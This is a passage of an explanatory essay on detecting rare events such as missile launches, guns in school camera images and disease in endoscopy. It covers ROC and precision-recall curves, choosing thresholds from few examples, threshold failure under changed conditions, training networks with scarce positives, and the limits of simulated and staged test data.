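Accuracy is as unhelpful here as it was for the missile tracks, because the imaginary detector classifies 99.9999 per cent of seconds correctly. Researchers therefore tend to report the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so it does not depend on the base rate.

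Suppose a detector's scores for positives and negatives follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. The table shows how it would perform on the year of missile tracks, with 65 real events among 78,000, and in the once-a-second example.

| Recall | False alarm rate | Precision on the missile tracks | False alarms a year at one decision a second |
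|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.0% | 1.6% | 1.6 million |
| 80% | 0.72% | 8.5% | 227,000 |
| 50% | 0.05% | 45% | 16,000 |

A detector with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent raises many false alarms when there are many negatives, because it flags 5 per cent of them. On an ROC plot, that rate lies close to the left-hand edge and looks negligible. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, blame this misjudgement on an intuitive but wrong reading of specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate and therefore seems high here, at 95 per cent.

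A precision-recall curve plots the first and third columns of the table against each other, which makes the large number of false alarms visible. The curve depends on the base rate, so engineers have to calculate it for the base rate they expect in use. At 95 per cent recall, the same detector has a precision of 95 per cent on a test set with as many real tracks as false ones, instead of 1.6 per cent.

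*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under the precision-recall curve is not in general the better single number for comparing detectors of rare events, although many researchers treat it as such. It can unduly reward improvements in groups where positives are more common. In missile warning, it could favour a detector that improved on a region with frequent launches over one that improved on a region with few. According to *Resolving power* (2023), this area gives more weight to performance at low false alarm rates, which is what users of a rare-event detector want, but a curve measured on few examples with strong imbalance is an imprecise estimate of the true one. With ten positives, for example, the measured recall can only change in steps of 10 percentage points.

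An area under the curve, such as ROC area, averages performance over many thresholds, including ones that nobody will use. One of Deng's detectors had an ROC area of 0.974. Deng ran it three times, each time using different images of defect-free products to build the detector and set the threshold. The area changed by only about 0.006, but at the chosen threshold the detector caught 29 of 33 small defects in one run and 15 in another. Anyone relying on a detector needs its recall and false alarm rate at the threshold in use, with an interval around each.

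### A threshold chosen on ten launches

Suppose engineers have ten recorded launches and set the threshold just low enough to detect them all. The threshold then depends on whichever launch has the lowest score, and the engineers see ten detections out of ten wherever it falls. With the bell-curve detector from the table, the median result is about 2,900 false alarms a year on the missile tracks. But one sample in 20 includes a very faint launch, which lowers the threshold enough to give more than 18,000 false alarms a year. Another one in 20 contains only bright launches, so the threshold gives fewer than 320 false alarms a year but misses more than 26 per cent of future launches.

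With 300 launches and a threshold that detects 279 of them, the number of false alarms would fall between roughly 1,900 and 4,100 in nine samples out of ten. The upper figure is still about twice the lower, but the range is narrow enough to plan staffing around.

On average, a threshold chosen to catch all of ten launches misses one future launch in 11. The same fraction limits conformal risk control, a method for choosing a threshold that guarantees the average miss rate stays within a set limit. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies the method to a network that finds objects such as vehicles in camera images. The method adds to the real images an imaginary one in which the detector misses everything, and accepts a threshold only if the average miss rate over all of them is within the limit. With ten launches instead of images, no threshold can meet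 a limit below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. A limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99 launches.

In medicine, researchers have mistaken this kind of scatter for a real difference between patients. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 produces a score for depression, and many small studies have found widely varying values for the best cutoff. Many researchers conclude that different groups of patients need different cutoffs. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports that small samples from a single population also produce varied cutoffs, by chance alone. Choosing the cutoff and measuring its accuracy on the same few patients also exaggerates the accuracy. With one fixed cutoff, the samples gave accuracy figures similar to those for the full population. An air force that set a separate threshold for each missile type, using ten launches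 of each, could also mistake chance variation for a real difference between missiles.

Engineers can also set the threshold without using the ten launches. Deng sets it at the 142nd lowest score among 150 images of sound products, so that at most eight score above it. With 97 per cent confidence, the false alarm rate on future products from the same source is then at most 10 per cent. Across nine combinations of detector and imaging method, the measured rate averaged between 4.8 and 6.8 per cent, while recall ranged from 9 to 71 per cent. The procedure doesn't control recall, but it leaves the few real events available for measuring it.

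### The same threshold in changed conditions

A threshold is also specific to the conditions in which engineers chose it. Several studies from 2026 measured the effect of changing those conditions. In some of them, the detector still ranked inputs fairly well, but its threshold had become useless.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a detector of synthetic speech. On recordings similar to its training data, its equal error rate was 0.21 per cent, meaning that at one threshold it missed 0.21 per cent of the fakes and rejected 0.21 per cent of the genuine speech. At the same threshold on a different collection, it missed only 0.3 per cent of the fakes but rejected 78.7 per cent of the genuine speech. A threshold chosen using the correct labels for that collection would have brought both error rates to 11.2 per cent, so most of the increase in error came from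 the threshold.

Zhou and Wang tried seven ways of correcting the scores without labelled examples from the new collection. The most successful treated the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, and fitted a new threshold between them. It cut the false alarm rate to 47.3 per cent. On another collection, in which 96 per cent of the recordings were fake, the same correction accepted every fake as genuine. It works only when the two classes are roughly balanced, so it is unsuitable for rare events, where both quarters would consist almost entirely of negatives.

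Weather and darkness cause similar problems for cameras. Taylor and colleagues chose a threshold on clear days that allowed their network to miss 20 per cent of objects. With the same threshold, it missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. New thresholds for night-time brought the miss rate back to 20 per cent but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. That is too many for driving, so changing the threshold could not solve the problem.

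Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, degraded photographs in 17 ways, such as blur, noise and fog, and ran a fixed person detector on them. The threshold with the best balance of precision and recall fell from about 0.27 on clear images to 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones. They built a monitor that estimates the right threshold from a single unlabelled image. It raised recall from 51 to 57 per cent, but false alarms also rose, from 0.15 to 0.33 per image. When they used the monitor to keep false alarms below 0.1 per image, the rate exceeded this limit in about 10 of 18 conditions. After they calibrated the monitor with labelled images, the rate stayed within the limit in all 18, though they do not guarantee this for untested conditions.

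Monitors of AI models behave similarly. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examines a detector that identifies compliance from a language model's internal activations. The researchers set a threshold in each of 20 domains and applied it in the other 19. The area under the ROC curve never fell below 0.79. A threshold set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate gave a tolerable median rate of 7 per cent in the other domains. But in the worst twentieth of cases, the rate was at least 26 to 31 per cent.

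If operating conditions change, a missile-warning crew could restore the old false alarm rate by resetting the detector's threshold on a few weeks of new negative examples. To check whether recall has fallen, the crew would also need launches observed under the new conditions, and there may be none.

### What each error costs

A standard argument sets the threshold by comparing the costs of the two errors. Taylor and colleagues express it with one number, λ, the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss. Suppose that an input has a probability *p* of containing the event. In units of one false alarm, raising an alarm costs 1 − *p* on average and raising none costs λ*p*. The alarm is worthwhile if λ*p* ≥ 1 − *p*, that is, if

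*p* ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

A user who would accept nine false alarms per avoided miss should therefore raise an alarm at a probability of 10 per cent.

The rule requires a true probability, but a network's score often isn't one. Suppose engineers train the once-a-second detector on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks. A score of 0.9 then means, at best, that inputs with that score are nine times as common among attacks as among non-attacks. With a base rate of one second in 50 years, the probability of an attack is only about 6 in a billion. Even a user with a λ of 1,000 should wait for evidence that is 1.6 million times as common among attacks as among non-attacks.

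The rule is hard to apply to an event without precedent because nobody knows either the odds of an attack or λ. About 65 years of missile warning without a nuclear attack are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with any average rate from zero to one attack every 22 years. That range assumes a constant risk, but a crisis could change the risk within a day. λ is also uncertain because it depends on what a false alarm leads to. If an analyst only has to look at a screen, the false alarm takes up a few minutes and λ could be enormous. A false alarm that leads to a retaliatory launch could be as harmful as a missed attack, which puts λ near 1. The strength of evidence required depends on λ multiplied by the odds of an attack, so if each is uncertain by a factor of 100, the required strength is uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

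I think the objection is right about using the formula to calculate a threshold for nuclear attack.

The formula remains useful for checking a threshold chosen another way, because every threshold implies a view of how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Accepting 32 false alarms a year to catch one attack in 50 years makes sense only if a missed attack is at least 1,600 times as bad as a false alarm. People who can't name a value for λ may still be able to judge whether 1,600 is too high. Strategic Command's separate settings for troops near the front and for an attack on North America amount to two values of λ.

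Operators can also set the threshold so that the detector raises only as many alarms a day as their staff can review. They can calibrate this threshold on negative examples alone, without estimating the base rate or how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The size of the staff then determines how many misses the operators accept, even if they never considered that tradeoff.

### A false alarm in Baltimore County

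The school system in Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced Omnilert's gun detector in 2023. The software searches images from the schools' existing cameras for objects that resemble firearms. The schools have more than 7,000 of these cameras according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), and 9,500 according to a state inspector general's report covered by The Banner, a local news outlet.

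On 20 October 2025, a student, Taki Allen, was eating a packet of Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. At 7:04 p.m. the software raised an alert. Safety staff looked at the images and cancelled it by 7:06. The principal, who had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture, did not notice the cancellation and reported a possible gun to the school's police officer at 7:17. That officer called the local precinct, and the first police arrived at 7:23. They drew their guns on Allen. Police also handcuffed and searched the four teenagers who filed a lawsuit in November 2026, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*.

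The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as it held something that extended slightly beyond the fingers, and not to the packet alone. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, adds that the object's reflective surface contributed, and that the software gave a 90 per cent probability of a firearm, according to the lawsuit.

If that figure were a true probability, nine in ten such alerts would involve a gun. The inspector general's figures, as Matthews reports them, suggest a much lower share for alerts in general. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts it passed on to the schools over two years, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police, so fewer than 4 in 10,000 flagged objects led to a justified call. The lawsuit describes more than 99 per cent of the alerts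 as false positives, which is a slight overstatement because some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

The software's false alarm rate per decision may still have been tiny. The Banner reports that staff received thousands of alerts. Suppose they received 4,000, which implies 100,000 flagged objects, and that the software made one decision per second for each of 7,000 cameras. It would then have flagged something in about one in 4.4 million decisions, a lower rate than the imaginary attack detector's.

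Most of those flags only required someone to look at a picture. The one at Kenwood led to an armed stop because a cancelled alert still reached people who could act on it, so the same software error can have very different consequences. A few weeks later, police searched Parkville High School after another Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

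A higher threshold might have prevented both incidents, but the Baltimore alerts contain almost no information about how many guns it would have missed. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over an alleged miss at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student in January 2025. A student injured in the attack alleges that Omnilert's software was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began, and that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting and distance limit detection. No court has established those allegations.

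## What a deep network learns from a handful of examples

Moving a threshold only trades misses against false alarms. The trade is better when the network's scores separate events from non-events well, and the network has to learn that separation from examples. Engineers with a few dozen real events therefore need them for both training and testing.

### The curse of rarity

Before each training step, the program takes a batch of examples, works out how the penalty on each one would change with each parameter, and averages the results. This average estimates the gradient, which gives the direction that would lower the penalty over all inputs. If the estimate is noisy, many steps go the wrong way.

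Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rare events make this estimate extremely noisy. Their theorem compares two ways of calculating it from the same batch. One averages the contributions of all inputs. The other sets the contributions of normal inputs to zero, keeps those of the rare events, and divides by the same batch size. The theorem has two conditions:

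- The contributions of normal inputs cancel out on average.
- The squared size of a contribution is the same on average whether or not the event is present.

Both estimates are then right on average, but if the events have a probability of 10^−*r*, the first estimate's variance is at least 10^*r* times the second's.

To prove this, let *Y* be the contribution of one input and *μ* the true gradient. With all inputs, the variance per input is E[*Y*²] − *μ*². With the rare events alone, it is 10^−*r* × E[*Y*²] − *μ*², because only that share of the squared contributions remains. This is at most 10^−*r* times the variance with all inputs.

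If *r* = 6, one input in a million is an event. Suppose that every event contributes +1 to the gradient of some parameter, while normal inputs contribute +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true gradient is then one millionth. Estimating it with a standard error of 10 per cent takes 100 million inputs if the program uses only the events among them, and 100 trillion if it uses every input, because the normal inputs add so much noise. Even without that noise, the program still needs about 100 events, which is roughly how many 100 million inputs contain.

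For the missile tracks, with 65 real events among 78,000, *r* is 3.1 and the factor is 1,200. For the imaginary detector that looks for a nuclear attack once a second, the factor is 1.6 billion.

Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, found a gap of this kind in a much simpler problem. They used gradient descent to find an extreme quantile of a bell curve, a value that random draws almost never exceed. A simulator let them use established techniques for reducing the variance of rare-event estimates. Without those techniques, gradient descent needed batches 10,000 times as large to be equally stable. Even with them, it failed from most starting points below the quantile, whatever the step size. Small steps made hardly any progress, and larger ones overshot so far that getting back took too long. Starting above the quantile, where the rare event is even rarer, solved the problem. The equivalent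 for a detector might be to start with one that raises too many alarms and train it to raise fewer, but Lam and Meesena did not test that on missile data or anything like it.

### Whether the negatives teach anything

The theorem's first condition is doubtful for a detector. Liu and Feng's example is a network that controls the traffic around a self-driving car and learns to provoke dangerous situations. Uneventful driving contains almost no information about how to do that. They add that the condition mainly simplifies the mathematics, and that it is enough for normal inputs to contribute far less than rare ones.

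A detector, by contrast, has to learn a boundary between negatives and positives. With the logarithmic penalty described earlier, a negative with score *p* pushes the network's output down with strength *p*, and a positive with the same score pushes it up with strength 1 − *p*. At the start of training, when all scores are near 0.5, the 77,935 negatives in a year of missile tracks push down with a total strength of about 39,000 and the 65 launches push up with about 32, so almost the whole gradient comes from the negatives.

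Once training has settled, the positives and negatives contribute equal totals in opposite directions, since otherwise shifting all the scores up or down would lower the penalty further. The negatives contribute nothing only if the network gives every one of them a score of zero.

Research on unbalanced data supports this arithmetic. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) explains theoretically why gradient descent first produces networks that follow the majority. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) describes the same early dominance of majority gradients, and warns that under extreme imbalance a network may end up always predicting the majority, which for a detector means never raising an alarm. The factor of 10^*r* does not apply literally to detectors, because the negatives pull the network strongly toward the majority answer as well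 as adding noise.

The number of events still limits what a detector can learn. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proved this for logistic regression, which calculates a probability from a weighted sum of features. The precision of the weights grows with the number of events, not with the number of inputs. Engineers can discard most negatives without losing precision, at least in large samples, as long as many more negatives than events remain. In the simplest case, where the features hardly affect the probability, keeping *k* negatives per event multiplies the variance of the weights by 1 + 1/*k*, so keeping one doubles the variance and keeping ten adds only 10 per cent. By this estimate, 650 negatives would be almost as useful as the year's 77,935.

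A deep network probably needs more than that, because it has to learn many kinds of negative separately. If a volcano produced one track during the year, a random sample of 650 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including it. With plentiful negatives, a network can learn what fires, glints and volcanoes look like, but not how a new missile differs from the ones on file.

### Memorising single events

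A network trained on few positive examples can fit each one separately instead of learning what they have in common. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) measures this memorisation as the chance that the network labels an example correctly when the training set includes it, minus the chance when the training set leaves it out. A value near 1 means that the rest of the data would not have led to the right label.

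Feldman proved that memorisation can be necessary for the best average accuracy. In this theory, the data consist of many subpopulations, some of them very rare, and a network cannot do well on a subpopulation until it has seen a member of it. Many subpopulations appear only once among *n* training examples. Such an example may represent a type worth learning, one that makes up about one in *n* future inputs. It may also be an outlier that will never recur, or a labelling mistake. One example is not enough to tell which, so the procedure that does best on average memorises them all. In Feldman's numerical illustration, with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, about 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and failing to fit them lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

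*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the training images, and compared those that had seen a given image with those that had not. For 888 of the 10,000 test images, correct classification depended strongly on particular memorised examples, and for 774 of these it depended on just one. When they removed the memorised examples and retrained, accuracy fell from 72 to 45 per cent on the 888 images, but only from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent on the whole test set.

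The strongest of these links almost always joined near-duplicates or photographs taken in one series. Most of the weaker links joined different photographs that looked very similar. If a warning crew has observed one test flight of a new missile, a network that memorises that flight will probably recognise another much like it, but may not recognise the same missile launched from a different place in different weather. Memorisation can also distort testing. If two satellites record the same launch and one track goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the network can pass the test from memory. Engineers therefore have to divide the data by launch, or better still by type of missile.

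*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, explains that the theory assumes rare subpopulations together make up a fair share of the data, such as 5 to 10 per cent, and that few labels are wrong. Real launches are 0.08 per cent of the missile tracks, so memorising them barely improves overall accuracy. They are still worth memorising because recall matters more than accuracy. Wrong labels also do more harm when positives are scarce. If one of the 65 tracks labelled as launches is really a forest fire, a network may memorise it and raise alarms at similar fires.

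### Incidental features and networks that differ by chance

Networks can also learn features that happen to accompany the event in the training data but have nothing to do with it, which researchers call shortcut learning. Some of these associations arise by chance. Suppose engineers have tracks from ten launches, and each track has 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each independently present in half of all tracks. About ten of the features will be present in all ten launches. A detector that required all of those features would catch every training launch and raise false alarms on only about one negative in 1,000, but it would also catch only about one future launch in 1,000.

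With 30 launches, the chance that even one such feature is present in all of them falls to about 1 in 100,000. More launches do not help if the coincidence is systematic. If every recorded launch took place at the same test range, a network can learn to recognise the range, and it will still perform well on the launches held out for testing because they took place there too.

A network can usually fit a training set with few positives in many ways, some based on the event and some on its surroundings. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed,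 which determines the starting parameters, among other things. On the ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large.

If those scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 copies would get about 25 per cent of the pixelated images right and the worst about 14 per cent. Engineers who ran only the ordinary test would have no reason to prefer one to the other. D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation when they tested networks for analysing retinal photographs on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. How much a network relied on a shortcut also varied with the seed.

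Later work has found that seeds matter even when conditions stay the same. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, used two different seeds to train the same design of detector for flaws, such as blur or pen marks, in scanned tissue slides. The two networks had almost the same overall score for precision and recall combined, 0.688 and 0.692, but their false alarm rates on clean slides were 4.15 and 2.82 per cent, reflecting different balances between misses and false alarms. A team that retrains a validated network therefore cannot assume that the old error rates still hold, even if nothing else has changed.

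Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculated how seed variation affects comparisons between medical-imaging methods. Published studies, each with at most a few hundred test cases, had found standard deviations of 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points between seeds. Sanchez and colleagues assumed 1 point for each method. The difference between two methods then has a standard error of at least √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 points, however large the test set. An observed lead has to exceed about 2.3 points before the chance that the other method is really better falls below 5 per cent. Averaging several networks reduces the variation, from 2.4 points to 0.5 for one detector of lymph-node metastases. But networks trained on the same launches at the same test range may well share a shortcut, which averaging would not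 remove.

### Resampling and reweighting

The simplest remedies give more weight to the positives in training. Engineers can show the network each launch more often, leave out some of the negatives, or multiply the penalty for errors on launches. To balance a year of missile tracks by repeating launches or raising the penalty, they have to count each launch about 1,200 times.

These methods can stop a network from learning never to raise an alarm. They assume that the recorded positives resemble future ones and that the network would recognise them if they weren't so outnumbered. They add no information about launches, and showing the network the same 65 launches 1,200 times each makes them easy to memorise. Wang proved that copying events can make logistic regression estimates less precise. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) reports that adjusting the weights damages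 the features a deep network learns and does little to move the boundary between the classes. One likely reason is that a deep network often ends up fitting every training example, and the weights have little effect once all the penalties are close to zero.

Liu and Feng put the limit of such methods at an imbalance of about 1,000 to 1, so the missile tracks, at 1,200 to 1, would be borderline. In safety-critical perception for driving, the imbalance often exceeds a million to 1. But a study of capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera that films the gut, suggests the ratio is a poor guide to difficulty.

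In *Rare Disease Classification in Video Capsule Endoscopy*, Patel and Jha (2026) used 47,238 labelled frames from 43 videos. The three rare findings were erosion (1.06 per cent of frames), fresh blood (0.95 per cent) and erythema, or reddening (0.34 per cent). These imbalances, between about 90:1 and 300:1, are well inside Liu and Feng's limit. With heavier penalties for errors on rare findings, the network recognised 5.4 per cent of the frames that showed them. With focal loss, which gives less weight to frames the network already classifies confidently, it recognised 5.1 per cent.

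Showing the network all classes equally often raised recall to 9.6 per cent, but with a standard deviation of 4.2 points between seeds. When Patel and Jha combined this sampling with their own method, the gain in recall came from two of the six seeds and was not statistically significant. The likely difficulty is that a few patients supply most of the frames of any rare finding, so the roughly 160 frames of erythema include many similar views of the same intestines and provide far fewer than 160 independent examples.

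Patel and Jha's method leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its scores using the rest of the video. If many other frames suggest erosion, the method raises the erosion score in every frame of that video. In one video with 47 erosion frames, the network had rated a frame 61 per cent normal and 39 per cent erosion, and the method raised the erosion score to 58 per cent. On GALAR, a larger collection with much rarer findings, recall rose from about 2 to 6 per cent, so the detector still missed about 94 per cent of the frames with findings. Recall counted by patient may be higher, since a doctor may need only one clear frame of each lesion.

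Another approach reduces the imbalance in steps. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, train a network in several stages to predict dangerous moments, raising the share of those moments in the data at each stage. This removes most of the easy negatives from the later stages, but it doesn't increase the number of distinct dangerous moments.

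### Pre-trained networks

Engineers can also start with a network already trained on a large collection of other data and adjust it using the few events they have. Often they train only the last layer and leave the other parameters fixed. A layer with 1,000 parameters has far fewer ways to fit ten launches than a network with 100 million. *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a review written for the nuclear power industry, uses the term "few-shot learning" for cases with fewer than ten labelled examples per class. According to the review, most deep-learning methods still perform poorly at that level because the examples contain too little information about the class.

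Pre-training relies on the earlier data having taught the network features that separate the event from everything else. This is plausible for guns, which appear in many ordinary photographs. It is less plausible for a missile's infrared track, but engineers can also pre-train on unlabelled images from the sensor itself, as they did for the wildfire network described earlier. The network then learns what the sensor's images normally look like, and needs the few labelled events only to learn which patterns matter.

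Patel and Jha compared nine network designs on the endoscopy frames. The larger of two versions of DINOv2, a network pre-trained on unlabelled images, had the highest recall for rare findings, at 7.6 per cent. The network they chose had 5.4 per cent but was better overall. DINOv2's recall had a standard deviation of 4.0 points between seeds, so its lead could easily be due to chance. They conclude that pre-training cannot raise recall for rare findings much, because the signal is just as limited. This may be too pessimistic as a general claim, because DINOv2 dates from 2023 and the result does not show what the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026 could do with the same frames.

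Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive in under 100 hours, presumably because they already know a great deal about the world, and suggest that large language and vision models could supply detectors with similar knowledge. If so, a detector might use descriptions of how rockets work to recognise a kind of launch that nobody has recorded.

Starting from a pre-trained network does not remove the effect of the seed. D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in pre-trained and fine-tuned language models. *MVC-Bench* (2026) trained medical models that combine images and text, using three seeds for each, and measured how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. The average mismatch varied little between seeds for some models, but had a standard deviation of 2.49 percentage points for one based on MedCLIP. An engineer who sets a threshold on confidence scores would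 have to check it again after every new training run.

Pre-training can also spoil a test. If footage of a rocket launch was on the internet when a company collected its training data, the network may have been trained on it. If so, the launch is not an independent test event, and with a commercial model the testers may be unable to check whether this happened.

### Training on normal data only

Anomaly detection uses no positive examples. Engineers train a network on normal inputs and treat any input that doesn't fit as a possible event. One common design learns to restore normal images from noisy versions. To check a new image, the detector adds noise to it, restores it with the network, and compares the result with the original. Large differences mark where the image is unlike the training data.

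Training on normal inputs avoids the curse of rarity because such inputs are plentiful. But the method assumes that events look unusual and that normal inputs do not. Both assumptions are doubtful in missile warning. A volcanic eruption is more unusual than a routine missile test, so a detector of unusual tracks would flag the eruption first. An enemy could also try to make an attack resemble ordinary activity. The assumptions fit much better in a factory, where almost any departure from the standard product is a defect.

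Moutselos and Maglogiannis rebuilt a detector of this design to find flaws in tissue slides and compared it with GrandQC, which its developers had trained on 420 slides with every flaw marked. They also tried a version that learned from some examples of flaws as well as clean tissue. The table gives the share of flawed pixels each detector found.

| Type of flaw | Trained on clean tissue only | With some examples of flaws | GrandQC |
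|---|---|---|---|
| Out of focus | 89% | 89% | 96% |
| Pen marks | 49% | 53% | 98% |
| Folded tissue | 45% | 46% | 82% |
| Air bubbles | 36% | 58% | 97% |
| False alarm rate on clean slides | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.0% |

GrandQC found more of every type at a similar false alarm rate, even though Moutselos and Maglogiannis had tuned the other detectors' thresholds on the test slides. Their version of the detector trained only on clean tissue may be weaker than the original, because they used 2,185 patches and the original developers reported using 63,000. But it still missed half of the pen marks, which are about as unlike tissue as anything on a slide. A network can sometimes restore an input well even when a person would easily notice that it is abnormal.

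The 89 per cent recall for blurred areas is also too high. Before scoring, the researchers' program excluded everything that did not look like tissue, including 41 per cent of the blurred areas, because blur makes tissue resemble the background. With those areas included, the recall of the version trained with examples falls to 53 per cent. Misses could go uncounted in the same way if a missile-warning program discarded faint tracks before they reached the detector.

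### A better detector without better evidence

These remedies can all reduce the miss rate, but none adds real events to the test set. In Patel and Jha's study, each test set had 25 videos, about seven of which showed a given rare finding. Only five of the 40 comparisons between their method and two others gave a difference that chance could not easily explain. Even if a detector found the disease in all seven patients, the upper confidence bound on its miss rate per patient would be 35 per cent.

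In the pathology slides, the training set contained 40 times as much air-bubble area as the test set, where the scored air bubbles came from only two slides. The detector trained with examples found 58 per cent of their area, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to 95 per cent. It may have learned a lot about air bubbles, but the test can't show whether it did. Across all flaws, the test set had 24 slides, but four of them contained 70 per cent of the scored flawed area. Moutselos and Maglogiannis calculate that the 24 slides were equivalent to about six of equal weight.

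When events are scarce, each one used to train a detector leaves one fewer to test it. Suppose an air force has 30 recorded launches. If it trains a detector on 20 and the detector finds the other ten, the upper bound on the miss rate is 26 per cent. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the same data. Engineers train 30 networks, each on 29 launches, and test each network on the launch left out. All 30 launches then help to evaluate the training procedure. But each launch tests a different network, and the one that goes into service is a 31st, trained on all 30 launches. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies are a reason not to treat such networks as interchangeable.

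A remedy can still give an assessor some confidence before any test, if it has reliably reduced misses in similar detectors. The endoscopy results are too uncertain to give much confidence. Anomaly detection helps in a different way, by leaving all the events for testing. If the air force trains a detector on normal tracks alone and the detector then finds all 30 launches, the upper bound on its miss rate is 9.5 per cent. A detector trained on all 30 launches may well be better, but its bound is 100 per cent until there are new launches to test it on.

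## Simulated and staged events in place of real ones

An air force with only 30 recorded launches can simulate more on a computer, stage them with real missiles, or use real events that resemble launches.

### Three kinds of substitute

Synthetic data are inputs that a program generates. To make a synthetic missile track, the program calculates how much heat the exhaust gives off, how much of it the air absorbs, and how the satellite's sensor would record the rest. Engineers can generate as many tracks as they like, including tracks of missiles that nobody has ever launched, and they know the correct label for each one. But anything they leave out of the program is missing from every track.

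Staged events are ones that people cause on purpose in front of the real sensor, such as a missile test launch or an actor carrying a replica gun past a school camera. The sensor and the weather are real, so nobody has to model them. But the organisers choose the time, place and equipment, so there is no surprise and no opponent trying to avoid detection.

Testers don't have to stage real events that are related to the one a detector is meant to find, but those events still differ from it. In January 2020, American satellites detected missiles fired by a real enemy, Iran, but there were over a dozen of them rather than the hundreds that a large nuclear attack could involve, and they carried conventional warheads.

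| Substitute for a nuclear attack | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack | The scale, and any missile or weather the engineers include | Whatever they left out or got wrong |
| Test launch | Real exhaust, atmosphere and sensor | Scale, surprise, enemy interference |
| Missiles fired in a regional war | Real exhaust, atmosphere and sensor, and a real enemy | Scale, and often the type of missile |

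In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, Saltini imagines that in 2029 the United States uses a deep network trained on synthetic data to warn of nuclear attacks. The network has detected every test launch so far, but now it reports a salvo of submarine-launched missiles that does not exist. The officers trust it because of its perfect record, and the United States launches a counterattack. People could easily make the same mistake in reality, because detecting every test launch is no evidence of how often the network raises false alarms.

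### Fake guns in real suitcases

Airports combine real and synthetic material in a method called threat image projection. Software inserts the X-ray image of a real gun or knife into the image of a harmless bag while a screener is at work, then records whether the screener reports it. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) describes how this measures screeners' performance and trains them on threats they rarely meet.

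Bhowmik, Wang and Gaus (2019), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, used the method to train deep networks. They started with X-ray images of 123 guns, gun parts and knives, and of 3,366 harmless bags. For each composite image, their program cut an object out of its plain background, rotated it by a random angle and placed it at a random position entirely inside a bag. It then blended the two images, leaving out pixels of the object that would have looked too bright there. They made 7,603 composites, matching their number of real images of bags with threats, so each object appeared about 62 times on average.

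They trained the same network architecture on each collection separately and tested each trained network on both. The table gives the mean average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged over the three object types.

| | Tested on real images | Tested on composites |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real images | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Trained on composites | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The two networks would seem equally good to someone who could test them only on composites, but their results differed on real images, most of all for knives (0.85 against 0.66). Bhowmik and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the objects in the composites. There were fewer different objects than in the real training images, and they did not include the ones in the real test images. A network trained on composites therefore faced unfamiliar knives in the real test but familiar ones in the composite test.

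When one simulator supplies both the training and the test data, testing can fail to reveal errors that a detector has learned from the simulator. Suppose a missile simulator makes every exhaust plume a little too steady. A network trained on its output may learn to recognise launches by that steadiness. It will then pass simulated tests of any size but miss real plumes that flicker.

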